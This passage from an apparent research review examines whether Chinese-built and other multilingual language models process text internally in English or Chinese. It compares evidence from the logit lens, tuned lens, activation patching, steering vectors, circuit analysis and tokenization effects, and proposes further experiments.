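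These results conflict with those for Qwen3, where both the 8-billion and the 32-billion-parameter models stayed close to English for most of their layers. The difference could come from the training data, which changed between the two versions, or from the measures. In the multiple-choice tests, the prompt listed the answer choices in the question's language, so a model could raise their probability by preparing to copy them. Tamo and colleagues instead decoded whatever the model was writing, which was often English. Each measure is therefore biased towards the result it produced, and applying both to the same model would show how much this bias affects the results.

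### Hidden states compared only with English

Other studies measure how similar hidden states are across languages, without decoding them into words. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that R1-distilled Qwen models follow an "English-centered latent reasoning pathway". Latent reasoning here means working towards an answer in the hidden states before writing it down. They tested models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in 11 languages, using 250 school mathematics problems and 60 harder ones from AIME.

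To keep each trace in the language of its problem, they opened it with a phrase in that language. They then cut the trace off at different points and asked for the answer immediately. Their latent reasoning score is

LRS = ∫ a(r) · (1 − g(r)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

Here r is the fraction of the trace that the model has written, a(r) is its accuracy at that point, and g(r) is the share of correct cases in which the answer already appears in the trace. A model scores highly if it can give the right answer before that answer appears in the trace.

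On the school problems, the largest model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in German, 0.45 in Chinese and 0.30 in Swahili. Chinese scored lower than German partly because the answer tended to appear earlier in Chinese traces. On AIME, the same model scored 0.06 in English and 0.03 in Chinese, which suggests it seldom reached the answers to hard problems before writing them. The scores measure how well a model solves problems given in each language, so they don't show which language its hidden states are closest to.

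Some of the early answers may have come from memory. When the researchers changed one number in school problems that a model had solved without a reasoning trace, it still gave the old answer about 30% of the time. They consider this an upper limit on memorisation, because about a tenth of the changed problems still had the same correct answer.

Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens, but only to track the right answer through the layers. The answer was always a number, written the same way in every language, so tracking it can't reveal the latent language. It rose in the lens's predictions in a similar way across the layers in all 11 languages, which suggests that the models use a similar procedure for each.

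The evidence that the models work internally in English is the cosine similarity between hidden states. For each problem, the researchers compared the hidden state at the end of a partial trace with the one at the same stage of the English version. The hidden states for Chinese, German, Russian and other languages with plenty of training data were close to those for English, while those for Japanese and Telugu were less close. German stayed close to English even on problems the model got wrong, so the similarity wasn't just a result of reaching the same right answer.

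Liu and colleagues compared each language with English and with an average of the remaining languages, but not with Chinese alone. The average could hide a strong similarity to Chinese. In an invented example, German has a similarity of 0.90 to English, 0.94 to Chinese and 0.80 on average to the eight other languages. Averaging Chinese with those eight gives about 0.82, so German would seem closest to English.

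- German and English: 0.90
- German and the average of the rest: (0.94 + 8 × 0.80) / 9 = 0.82

English looks like the centre, although German is closer to Chinese.

Even if English were the closest language to all the others, it wouldn't have to be the anchor. Suppose the hidden state for a problem in language *l* is a shared part *s*, the same in every language, plus a part *n* peculiar to that language:

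h_l = s + n_l

If *s* has length 1 and the peculiar parts are at right angles to *s* and to each other, the similarity of languages *a* and *b* is

cos(h_a, h_b) = 1 / √((1 + |n_a|²) · (1 + |n_b|²))

A model might have a smaller language-specific part for languages it handles well. In an invented example, |n|² could be 0.10 for English, 0.15 for Chinese, 0.20 for German and 1.00 for Swahili.

| | English | Chinese |
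|---|---|---|
| German | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Swahili | 0.67 | 0.66 |

English is the closest language to both German and Swahili, but the shared part contains no English. The same pattern of similarities could therefore come from either a model that reasons in English or one that reasons in shared concepts and handles English best.

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, also used English as the only reference. They gave Qwen3-8B English questions, made it write its traces in 15 languages, and averaged the hidden states over all tokens of the traces. The languages occupied separate regions at every layer shown, including the middle ones. Chinese was among the closest to English, along with French, Spanish and German.

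The charts place English at the centre and every other language at its measured distance from English. A chart with Chinese at the centre would be equally valid. The separate regions are also hard to interpret, because the traces were written in different languages and the averages include the hidden states of every written token.

Liu and colleagues already have hidden states for both Chinese and English, so they could repeat their comparison with Chinese as the reference without running new problems. If most languages were closer to Chinese than to English, that would count against an English-centred pathway. If they were closer to English, the result would still fit both explanations, and researchers would need to decode or change the hidden states to tell the two explanations apart.

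## Changing hidden states to test what they do

The logit lens shows which tokens a hidden state resembles, but not whether the model uses that resemblance. Suppose Baichuan 2 is reading an English sentence and one of its middle layers decodes to 写 (write). The lens would give this result whether the later layers turn 写 into "write" or ignore the part of the hidden state close to 写 and work out "write" from the rest. In the second case, the Chinese would be a by-product of training on two languages.

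Researchers can tell these cases apart only with an intervention, in which they change the hidden state, let the remaining layers run as usual, and see whether the output changes. If removing the part close to 写 makes no difference to the answer, the model wasn't using it. Nobody appears to have done exactly this with a Chinese-built model. Existing interventions mostly test whether a model shares concepts between languages, not which language those concepts are closest to.

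### Copying a hidden state from one translation into another

In activation patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another run. Dumas and colleagues did this with the smallest Llama-2, numbering its layers from 0 to 31. They used two prompts at a time, each with five solved translations before the word to be translated:

- The source prompt asks for the German "Buch" (book) in Italian. The right answer is "libro".
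- The target prompt asks for the French "citron" (lemon) in Chinese. The right answer is 柠檬.

Both prompts end with an opening quotation mark, after which the answer should come. The researchers ran the source prompt, saved the hidden state at the quotation mark after one layer, and wrote it over the hidden state at the same layer and position in the target run. They repeated this for every layer with 200 pairs of prompts. The answer depended on the layer:

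| Layer of the copied hidden state | Most probable answer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | Lemon, in Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | Lemon, in Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | Book, in Italian |

Copying the hidden state at layers 12–16 makes the model answer "limone", the Italian for lemon, which is the right answer to neither prompt. At these layers, the copied state seems to contain the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the word to be translated, so the model still takes the word from the target prompt, where "citron" is unchanged. From layer 17, the copied state also contains the concept of a book, and the model outputs "libro".

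Copying from layers 0–11 makes no difference, apparently because the quotation mark's hidden state contains nothing about the particular task yet. To check this, the researchers used source prompts that set an impossible task, with random words in random languages. Copying from layers 0–11 of these prompts didn't lower the model's accuracy on the target prompt either.

Llama-2 therefore seems to determine the answer's language before its word. This also explains why the fourth combination, "book" in Chinese, never appeared. Once the hidden state at the quotation mark contains the concept "book", it already contains Italian.

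To get that combination, the researchers patched a different position, the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced the hidden states at "citron" with those from "Buch", at a chosen layer and all later ones. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered 书 (book). When they started later, it answered 柠檬 (lemon), because the hidden state at the quotation mark already contained information from "citron".

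### Averaging a concept over five languages

Two explanations fit these results. Llama-2 might represent a concept separately from any language, then express it in the language the prompt requires. Or it might always represent a concept as a word in a particular language, and have a separate way of translating between each pair of languages. If the second explanation is right, the hidden state from "Buch" represents the German word for book, and the model applies its German-to-Chinese translation.

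To choose between them, Dumas and colleagues ran five source prompts that asked for translations of the same concept, from German to Italian, Dutch to Finnish, Chinese to Spanish, Spanish to Russian, and Russian to Korean. They then put the average of the five hidden states into the French-to-Chinese prompt in place of the one for lemon.

If concepts are separable from language, each of the five hidden states *h* again splits into a shared part *s* and a language-specific part *n*, and averaging gives

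average of h_1 to h_5 = s + (n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4 + n_5) / 5

Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged. If the five language parts have the same length and are at right angles to each other, their average is only 1/√5, or about 45%, as long as each one. The concept should therefore be at least as clear as before. But if the model needs information about the source language to translate, mixing five languages should interfere with the translation and make 书 less probable.

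Instead, 书 became more probable than with a single source prompt. The researchers compare the effect to a majority vote: if the model misreads the word in one language, the other four can outweigh the error. Averaging over five different sets of German-to-Italian examples brought no improvement, so the benefit came from using several languages.

Chinese was among the five input languages, so one of the averaged hidden states came from a prompt containing 书, the right answer, and that prompt alone could account for some of the increase. A further experiment makes this less of a concern. The researchers had Llama-2 write dictionary definitions of averaged concepts, and for definitions in French they used source prompts with no French in them. Across the languages tested, the definitions were about as good as those the model wrote when asked directly, or better.

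### What a single pivot language would predict

The averaging test is stronger evidence against separate translations for each pair of languages than against a pivot through English. If Llama-2 first translated every word into English, "Buch", "boek" and 书 would all become "book". The average of five versions of "book" would still be "book", which the model could then translate into Chinese.

| Test | Separate translation for each language pair | One pivot language | Concepts separate from language | Result for Llama-2 |
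|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation mark, layers 12–16 | limone | limone | limone | limone |
| Word to be translated, one source prompt | 书 | 书 | 书 | 书 |
| Word to be translated, average of five | 书 less probable | 书 as probable or more | 书 as probable or more | 书 more probable |

The explanations predict different results only in the last row, where a pivot and a language-neutral concept still predict the same result. The experiment suggests that the model can separate concepts from the languages of the prompt, but it doesn't show whether the shared part is itself an English word. The low token energy that Wendler and colleagues measured in Llama-2 is evidence that it isn't.

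The same limitation would apply to a model with a Chinese pivot. If Qwen turned every word into Chinese, it would also pass the averaging test.

### Patching Qwen1.5 and Qwen3.5

The only Qwen model in the study by Dumas and colleagues is Qwen1.5 with 7 billion parameters. In the first test, the Italian word for "lemon" had a lower peak probability in Qwen1.5, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B than in Llama-2. The researchers suggest that these three models compute the language and the concept in layers that overlap more than Llama-2's do. The paper's text gives no layer numbers for Qwen1.5.

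They also report that averaging improved the translations of every model they tried, which suggests that Qwen1.5 shares concepts between languages too. An earlier version of the paper, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), shows Qwen1.5's results for the first test, but the only labelled curves for the averaging test are for the Llama models and Mistral.

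These results do not show whether Qwen1.5's concepts are closer to Chinese or to English. The target prompt required an answer in Chinese, so Chinese would appear whatever the model's latent language was. A French-to-Italian target prompt would be more informative if the researchers also tracked the Chinese and English words for each concept.

Qian and Scherrer patched a newer model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, while it translated whole sentences. They looked for sentences that the model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the hidden state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one.

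To find out what the copied hidden state contributed, one experiment compared it with three substitutes: a hidden state from a different sentence, an average over many sentences, and the average difference between successful and failing runs. If all four have the same effect, they must be transferring something general, such as the language of the answer. If the copied state, which comes from the same sentence, works better than the substitutes, it is also transferring content.

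| Model | Number of layers | Output switches to English | Content starts to transfer | Closely related languages separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 34 | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 32 | Layer 18 | Layer 19 | Layer 28 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 32 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |

In Qwen3.5, all four versions switched the output to English at layer 18, with no significant difference between the right sentence and a wrong one. At layer 19, the right sentence gave clearly better translations. The last column comes from pairs such as Norwegian and Swedish, which the model distinguished only at much later layers. Qian and Scherrer conclude that all three models default to English first, then add the content, and set the final language last.

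The order of language and content matches the results for Llama-2. The claim about English is less certain, because the layers in the third column come from successful prompts that asked for English. A hidden state from such a prompt should push the output towards English even if the model has no bias towards English.

The better argument for English as a default is that it takes effect earlier than other languages. But in Gemma, other widely used languages written in Latin letters also take effect early, and in Llama-2, Italian took effect before the concept did. English may therefore be one of several languages that a model can select early.

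In Gemma, hidden states from prompts that asked for Chinese switched at most 44% of Khmer translations into Chinese, while those from English prompts switched 68% to 94% of the outputs. Non-English languages mostly took effect at layers 22–24. The same comparison in Qwen3.5 would give direct evidence about its latent language. If Chinese took effect at layer 18, it would have the same early role as English. If it took effect at around layer 28, English would have a special role even in a model built in China.

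### Steering Chinese text with English words

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states to push its output in a chosen direction. Wu and colleagues used it to test whether the similarity they had found between English and Chinese hidden states affects what a model writes. They ran the experiment on Llama-2 and Llama-3, not on Baichuan 2.

The researchers subtracted the layer-17 hidden state for "Bad" from the one for "Good" and multiplied the difference by five. They added the result at layer 17, at the beginning of the text, while the model continued 1,000 openings of Chinese product reviews. To make the reviews more negative, they reversed the subtraction. They repeated this with the Chinese words 好 (good) and 坏 (bad), and ran a similar test on Spanish text. Separate models scored each continuation's sentiment, fluency and relevance to the opening.

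The English words changed the sentiment of the Chinese reviews about as effectively as the Chinese words did. Steering barely affected fluency in Llama-3. Perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, was 11.06 without steering and between 10.78 and 11.36 with it.

Steering Llama-2 with English words sometimes worked better than steering it with words in the text's own language. Steering Spanish text towards negative sentiment with Spanish words left the sentiment score almost unchanged (0.143 against 0.144), while English words lowered it to 0.097. Using Chinese words to make Chinese reviews more positive raised the average perplexity from 14.63 to 545.94. Perplexity varied greatly across the ten runs, so the text probably became incoherent in only a few of them. With English words, the average perplexity was 14.14.

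So the later layers of the Llama models can use a vector made from English words while writing Chinese. This is stronger evidence for shared concepts than the similarity of hidden states, because the vector changed the output. But it is only weak evidence that the concepts are English in character, since vectors made from Chinese words usually worked as well.

Schut and colleagues compared languages more directly by steering four models towards topics such as animals, using vectors made from sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They counted steering as successful when the model wrote the target word in a sentence that made sense. English vectors generally worked better than the others, including those from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the models worked in a language-neutral space, vectors from all the languages would be about equally effective.

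That argument holds only if the vectors are equally good in every language. A model that works best in English may also produce the clearest vector for "animal" from English sentences, even if the concept is language-neutral. None of the four models was built in China, and the researchers list Mandarin as a training language only for Aya-23.

### The missing mirror experiment

No published study appears to have used Chinese words to steer the English output of Baichuan 2 or Qwen. Researchers could do this by adding the difference between a model's hidden states for 好 ("good") and 坏 ("bad") while it continues English reviews.

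Success would show that the model can use a vector made from Chinese words while writing English. But that alone wouldn't show that the model works in Chinese, just as Wu and colleagues' result doesn't show that Llama works in English. The experiment would have to compare languages, ideally on text that is in neither Chinese nor English. If Qwen were continuing Spanish reviews, for example, the possible results would mean different things:

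- If Chinese words worked best, its concepts would seem to be closer to Chinese.
- If English words worked best, they would seem to be closer to English.
- If all three languages worked equally well, the concepts would seem to be shared without a dominant language.
- If Spanish words worked best, the model might be working in the language of the text.

In such a comparison, the vectors for all three languages should have the same length, since a longer vector has a larger effect. The words also differ in meaning, because 好 can mean "very" or "OK" as well as "good", and 坏 can mean "broken". Using many pairs of words, or whole sentences as Schut and colleagues did, would reduce this problem. Testing each language's vector on text in that language first would help rule out a poor vector as the cause of a weak result.

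In the nearest existing experiment, Lim and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 questions in languages other than English and added a vector to its hidden states that pushed them towards those for English. The 3-billion-parameter model became more accurate, and its answers agreed more often with its English ones. On two of the test sets, the 32-billion-parameter model's answers also became more consistent, but its accuracy seems to have fallen somewhat.

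This suggests that English is useful to the smaller model, which fits the earlier finding that its middle layers are closer to English. It doesn't show that English is more useful than Chinese. Testing that would require pushing the same hidden states towards Chinese, and an equal improvement would mean that English has no special role.

Schut and colleagues used another method that would be easy to apply to Qwen. They took a question about a country's capital in two languages, mixed the two hidden states in varying proportions, and had the model answer from the mixture. The answers remained about as accurate, but Llama-3.1-70B was more likely to answer in English than in German. Mixing Chinese and English hidden states in Qwen would show which language it is more likely to answer in, although that tendency might come from the last layers, which determine the output language, rather than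 from the middle ones.

### Chinese and English circuits

Another way to study a model is to find its circuit for a task, meaning the components that the answer depends on. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits in three small models: GPT-2, trained on English; a compressed version of CPM, trained on Chinese; and BLOOM, which is multilingual. The GPT-2 and CPM models are easy to compare because they have the same architecture and number of parameters.

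The task was to complete sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the researchers had the sentences and names translated into Chinese. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found that it solves the task in three steps, using attention heads, which are the parts of a layer that collect information from earlier tokens:

1. Some heads detect that one name, Susan, occurs twice.
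2. Others reduce the attention that later heads pay to that name.
3. A last group copies the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

In BLOOM, largely the same heads did the same jobs in English and Chinese. The correlation between how often each head was active in the two languages was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one when both were in English.

The two single-language models also had nearly the same circuit, although they were trained on entirely different text. One of the small differences was that GPT-2 had heads that lower the scores of names, whereas CPM had a head that lowers the score of the repeated name.

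CPM had learned only Chinese, so it can't have converted Chinese into English, yet it arrived at much the same steps as GPT-2. The steps may come from the task. If Qwen processes Chinese and English with the same circuit, that is therefore not evidence that it converts either language into the other.

Zhang and colleagues studied the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on a task where English and Chinese differ. In English, the model had to complete pairs such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also walked". Chinese verbs don't change form for the past tense, so in the Chinese version the model only had to repeat the verb.

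Qwen2 used some components for both languages and others mainly for English. Heads in layer 21 promoted the right verb in both. Two heads in layer 19 promoted past-tense forms. The researchers describe the activity of only one of these, which was often active in English but not in Chinese. When they switched off the feed-forward networks (the parts that process each position on its own) in the last few layers, accuracy in English fell from 97% to 47%. In Chinese, the right verb was the top prediction in about 25% of cases both before and after the change.

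In one example from this experiment, the prompt was in English and the right answer was "visited". With the late feed-forward networks switched off, the top predictions included "visit", "visits", and two Chinese words for "visit", 参观 and 访问. The task contained no Chinese, and the Chinese words had the right meaning. The check on Baichuan 2's middle layers did not provide this evidence.

The example suggests that the last layers of Qwen2 normally help to turn a concept close to both languages into the right English form. It isn't evidence that the model works in Chinese rather than English, since English forms of the verb appeared too. It is a single example from a very small model. Counting such words over all 62 verbs in the test would show whether it is typical.

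### Small models with chosen language mixes

Researchers can avoid the problem of undisclosed training data by training their own models. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, using English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20% to 90% of the data, depending on the model, and the other four languages shared the rest equally, so Chinese ranged from 2.5% to 20%. The team also trained one model on equal parts German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with no English.

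The larger models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. To study them, the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, which breaks down a model's activity into many features that each respond to particular kinds of text. They scored how multilingual each feature is by its entropy:

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_5 log p_5) / log 5

Here p_1 to p_5 are the shares of the feature's activity in each of the five languages. A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. A feature that responds equally to Chinese and English, and to none of the others, scores 0.43.

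In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end. This pattern was the same whatever the share of English in the training data, even in the model trained without English. A shared middle stage therefore doesn't require English or any other dominant language.

The mix of languages in the training data still had some effect. The overlap between the features for English and other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English in the mix increased. This overlap score can't show whether the shared features are closer to English or to Chinese, because it treats all languages alike.

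The researchers also switched off late-layer features that respond only to one language and switched on those for another. The right word in the new language then rose substantially in the model's ranking, though it usually took further adjustments to make it the top prediction. This supports the idea that the last layers express a shared concept in a particular language.

Further training on Chinese, German or Arabic changed the late layers most. This may help explain why English was still the main language in the middle layers of most of the Llama-2 models that Zhong and colleagues tested after further training in another language. That training may mainly have changed how the models produce the new language, and left the middle layers closer to English.

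These experiments don't test a Chinese-dominant model, because Chinese never made up more than a quarter of the training data. Swapping the roles of Chinese and English in the 90% mix would produce one, with everything else the same. Researchers could then apply the logit lens and the steering test to both models. They could also follow the change during training with the patching method of Dumas and colleagues, which *When Meanings Meet* (2026) already uses to study how shared concepts emerge. If the middle layers leaned towards English in one model and Chinese in the other, the training mix would have to be the cause.

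## How far the measuring methods can be trusted

Most of the evidence about which language Chinese-built models use internally comes from the logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues compared the lens with two other methods on the same hidden states and found that the answer depends on the method. None of their 12 models belongs to the Baichuan, Qwen or ChatGLM families, so we can only infer that their results apply to those models. The lens also has problems specific to Chinese, because models differ greatly in how they split Chinese text into tokens.

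### Three methods on the same hidden states

The 12 models include GPT-2, Llama-2, Llama 3.1, Aya-23, EuroLLM and Apertus, and the tests cover up to 27 languages, including Chinese. The researchers estimated the language of a hidden state in three ways:

- **Logit lens.** They used the plain version, without any correction.
- **Tuned lens.** They used the method of Belrose and colleagues, which first corrects the hidden state with a matrix A and a vector b. Each layer has its own A and b, and training adjusts them until the decoded probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible.
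- **Gaussian model.** They ran up to 100 prompts per language through the model and, at each layer, fitted a bell-shaped cloud to the hidden states from each language. They then checked which cloud a new hidden state fits best. This method ignores the vocabulary.

In symbols, the second and third methods are

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A · h + b)

q(z|h) = N_z(h) / Σ N_y(h), summed over all candidate languages y

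Here N_z(h) is the density of language z's cloud at the point h. If the Hindi cloud is three times as dense there as the English one and the others are negligible, the hidden state counts as 75% Hindi and 25% English.

The main comparison used exam questions in ten languages, including Chinese but not English. With each lens, the researchers decoded short continuations from an intermediate layer and ran a language-identification program on them.

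The plain logit lens found much more English than the other two methods, which favoured the language of the question. The gap between the lens and the Gaussian model was widest in the third quarter of the layers. In Llama 3.1, for example, the lens still found a lot of English there, while the Gaussian model favoured the question's language. Both methods found little English in the late layers of Apertus.

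The methods also gave different results for when languages mix. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, the Gaussian model at first assigned hidden states clearly to one language, but this certainty dropped sharply in the early layers and recovered later. The decoded language generally changed much later in the network.

Two of the models, OLMo-2 and Apertus, have public snapshots from different stages of training. The researchers checked how often decoding and the Gaussian model gave the same leading language in ten snapshots of each, taken between about 210 billion and 4 trillion training tokens. Agreement was low throughout, especially in Apertus, so the conflict between the two methods doesn't disappear with more training.

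### What the disagreement means for Chinese models

The Gaussian model shows which language's text usually produces hidden states similar to a given one, whereas the lens shows which tokens that state is close to.

If Llama-2 turned every Hindi word into English internally, the researchers would have fitted the Hindi cloud to hidden states that were already converted. New Hindi text would land in the same cloud, and the method would classify it as Hindi unless the Hindi and English clouds overlapped. A low English share from the Gaussian model is therefore weak evidence against a pivot through English.

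The same problem would arise with Baichuan 2. If it were given English text, a Gaussian model would probably give English as the language even if the nearest tokens were Chinese, so an English result wouldn't refute a Chinese result from the lens.

Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right. Their finding that the lens gives more English may not hold for Chinese-built models. In Baichuan 2, the lens might be biased towards English, Chinese or neither.

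One of their results is relevant to the conflicting findings for Baichuan 2, which chat training might explain. They expected chat versions of models to show more English than base versions, because chat training examples are often less multilingual, but found only modest differences and no systematic shift towards English. If the same holds for Baichuan 2, chat training is unlikely to explain much of the conflict.

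### Errors in the logit lens itself

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens. They averaged its predictions over a large amount of text and compared this average with that of the model's final predictions. In the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times as large as the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

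Belrose and colleagues use "bias" for the difference between what a lens reads from the middle layers and what the model outputs, but a real latent language would also produce this difference. If Llama-2 passes through English whenever it writes Chinese, its middle layers will contain far more English than its output. Belrose and colleagues wanted a lens that predicts the output, so they treat the extra English as an error, though it may be the very thing that researchers studying latent languages are looking for. The size of the bias alone can't show whether the model really passes through English or the lens favours English tokens whatever the text means.

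The lens's top prediction can also be the token the model has just read rather than a plausible next one. This happened often in more than half of BLOOM's layers. This error would make a model seem to work in the language of its input. It could inflate the amount of Chinese found when a model reads Chinese prose, but it can't explain the Chinese found in Baichuan 2's layers when that model reads English.

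The lens is least reliable in the early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, therefore uses it only on the last ten layers. In the study of Baichuan 2 on English Wikipedia, the dominant language was most prominent in the early and middle layers, which means that much of that study's evidence comes from the layers where the lens is least reliable.

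### How tokenization distorts the count of Chinese

UTF-8, the usual text encoding, stores each common Chinese character as three bytes. If a model's vocabulary has no token for a character, the model has to write it byte by byte. This often happens in Llama-2, whose vocabulary has just over 600 Chinese tokens, according to *Ziya2* (2023).

For example, the bytes of 准, the first character of 准备 (preparation), are E5, 87 and 86 in hexadecimal. When Zhong and colleagues had Llama-2 translate "préparation" into Chinese, the first token of the right answer was the byte E5. But 4,096 characters begin with that byte, including some that only Japanese uses. The Chinese 图 (picture, E5 9B BE) and its Japanese counterpart 図 (E5 9B B3) differ only in the last byte. *Bit-level BPE* (2025) describes the same overlap of first bytes across Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

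When a model writes Chinese characters as bytes, different scoring rules can err in opposite directions. Wendler and colleagues counted a valid first byte towards the Chinese word, which can overstate the role of Chinese because the model may be about to write a different character that starts with the same byte. The whole-word score used by Zhong and colleagues can understate it, because a two-character word written in bytes takes six tokens.

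Byte tokens are a smaller problem in Chinese-built models. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the characters Qwen3.8 splits into bytes in Chinese text are rare, such as 讷 and 厝. In Chinese web text, though, the rate of splitting was about five times as high for MiniCPM5, a small model whose vocabulary is about half as large. The main risk is in comparisons with Llama-2, where byte tokens affect one model much more than the other.

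Whole characters that Chinese shares with Japanese are also ambiguous. They include several answers in the original Llama-2 test, such as 花 (flower), 雪 (snow) and 山 (mountain). If the lens returns 花 in Baichuan 2, it is more likely to be Chinese than Japanese, because the model was trained mainly on Chinese and English. This inference is weaker for Qwen3, which was trained on many more languages.

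Models also split the same word into different numbers of tokens. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives 0.61 tokens per Chinese character for Baichuan 2 and 1.46 for Llama, while the two are almost equal on English. The whole-word score therefore penalises Chinese more in Llama-2 than in Baichuan 2. Some of the difference between the two models on Chinese cloze questions could come from the scoring, but the scoring can't explain why English appeared in Llama-2 and hardly at all in Baichuan 2.

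### How much Chinese would appear by chance

Vocabularies also differ in how many Chinese tokens they contain. The table gives counts for several models from *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and the figure for Llama-2 from *Ziya2*.

| Model | Vocabulary | Chinese tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 32,000 | Just over 600 | 2% |
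| Qwen | 151,851 | 24,953 | 16% |
| Yi | 64,000 | 21,353 | 33% |
| ChatGLM3 | 64,789 | 30,922 | 48% |
| Baichuan 2 | 125,696 | 70,394 | 56% |

The last column shows how much Chinese a perfectly even lens output would contain: 56% in Baichuan 2 but only 2% in Llama-2.

This is roughly the baseline missing from the Wikipedia study, although the exact value for its language score would differ somewhat. A Chinese lead in Baichuan 2 would mean little unless the Chinese share was well above this baseline.

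Qwen's low share has the opposite effect. If most tokens in its middle layers were Chinese, that would be hard to attribute to chance, but a small amount of Chinese might be just noise. The raw percentages for Baichuan 2 and Qwen are therefore not directly comparable.

Real noise is unlikely to be perfectly even, and some Chinese tokens come from web clutter. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) found gaming terms in the vocabularies of Qwen2 to Qwen3 and a token for 发自简书app (sent from the Jianshu app) in GLM-4's vocabulary. If the lens returned that token in the middle of an English sentence, it would count as Chinese in a language score.

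### One hidden state read three ways

Even when the lens works well, the result can depend on how researchers count tokens. Suppose a bilingual model is translating "préparation" into German, and the lens gives these probabilities at a middle layer (the numbers are invented).

| Token | Word it could begin | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| prepar | preparation | 0.32 |
| pre | preparation | 0.02 |
| 准备 | 准备 | 0.21 |
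| 准 | 准备 | 0.12 |
| Byte E5 | 准备 | 0.04 |
| All others, each below 0.05 | – | 0.29 |

Three common rules give three answers:

- **Most probable token.** "prepar" comes first with 0.32, so the hidden state counts as English.
- **Sum of all valid starting tokens.** English gets 0.32 + 0.02 = 0.34 and Chinese gets 0.21 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.37, so it counts as Chinese.
- **Tokens above 40%.** No token qualifies, so it counts as neither.

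The second result depends on the ambiguous byte, E5. Without it, the Chinese total falls to 0.33, below the English total. The cut-off also matters. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) uses 10%, which would keep both languages here.

Taking only the top token undercounts a language when its probability is split among several tokens for the same word. Adding up the probabilities of the word's possible starting tokens fixes this, but some of those tokens could also begin other words. A high threshold removes noise, but also hidden states that are close to two languages.

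If "prepar" had a probability of 0.8, all three rules would give English. The choice of rule matters most when two languages have similar probabilities, which is more likely in a balanced bilingual model than in Llama-2. Published studies have used all three rules, which may explain some of their conflicting results.

### Reasons to take decoding seriously

The lens's results vary in the expected direction with a model's training, so the lens doesn't return English for every model. This variation appears both in the cloze tests of Llama-2 and Baichuan 2 and in Bayazit and colleagues' comparison of more and less multilingual models.

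Differences in vocabulary could explain part of this pattern, because developers who add Chinese training data often add Chinese tokens too. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023) reports that the first Chinese LLaMA had a vocabulary of 49,953 tokens, up from 32,000. But vocabulary can't explain changes within a single model, because its vocabulary is fixed. Baichuan 2 leaned towards English or Chinese depending on which languages it was translating between.

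The training snapshots provide another check, because a model's vocabulary stays the same during training. In Apertus, the leading decoded language became much clearer between about 20% and 40% of the way through training, so the lens must be detecting something the model learned. But most of this change was in the last quarter of the layers, so it is weaker evidence about the middle ones.

Sometimes the decoded tokens also have the right meaning. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits a token's score into contributions from groups of features. On a passage from Dickens, the lens returned a Chinese token for "worst" in a Qwen model and the English word in Ministral, a Mistral model. One group of features for superlatives and another for "bad" contributed to both scores. So the Chinese token seems to have scored highly because of its meaning, although one example can't show how common this is.

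Patching also supports the lens to some extent. Qian and Scherrer found that the lens mostly reproduced their patching results. When the model translated into Chinese, English became more probable from layer 16 and Chinese characters only from layer 24.

The tuned lens corrects much of the plain lens's bias, but it is trained to match the model's final output. If Llama-2 passes through "flower" on the way to 花, the tuned lens can do best in training by learning to turn "flower" into 花. This would remove the signal Wendler and colleagues were looking for, so they chose the plain lens.

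Such a correction may be easy to learn. In the Japanese model Swallow, Zhong and colleagues could turn decoded English words into Japanese ones by adding a single average vector, and the tuned lens also adds a vector, b. Bayazit and colleagues trained their tuned lenses on equal amounts of text in 27 languages, so one fixed vector wouldn't work for all of them, but the matrix A could adjust the correction to the language of the text. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that such a correction may be why their tuned lens found less English.

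The tuned lens still picks up information the model uses, though it may translate that information into the output language. When Belrose and colleagues removed the directions in the hidden states that most affected the lens's predictions, this tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's own output too.

When Baichuan 2 reads English, a tuned lens's training would push its output towards English. The lens might therefore give English even if the model were passing through Chinese. If it gave Chinese with the right meaning despite that training, this would be strong evidence of a detour through Chinese.
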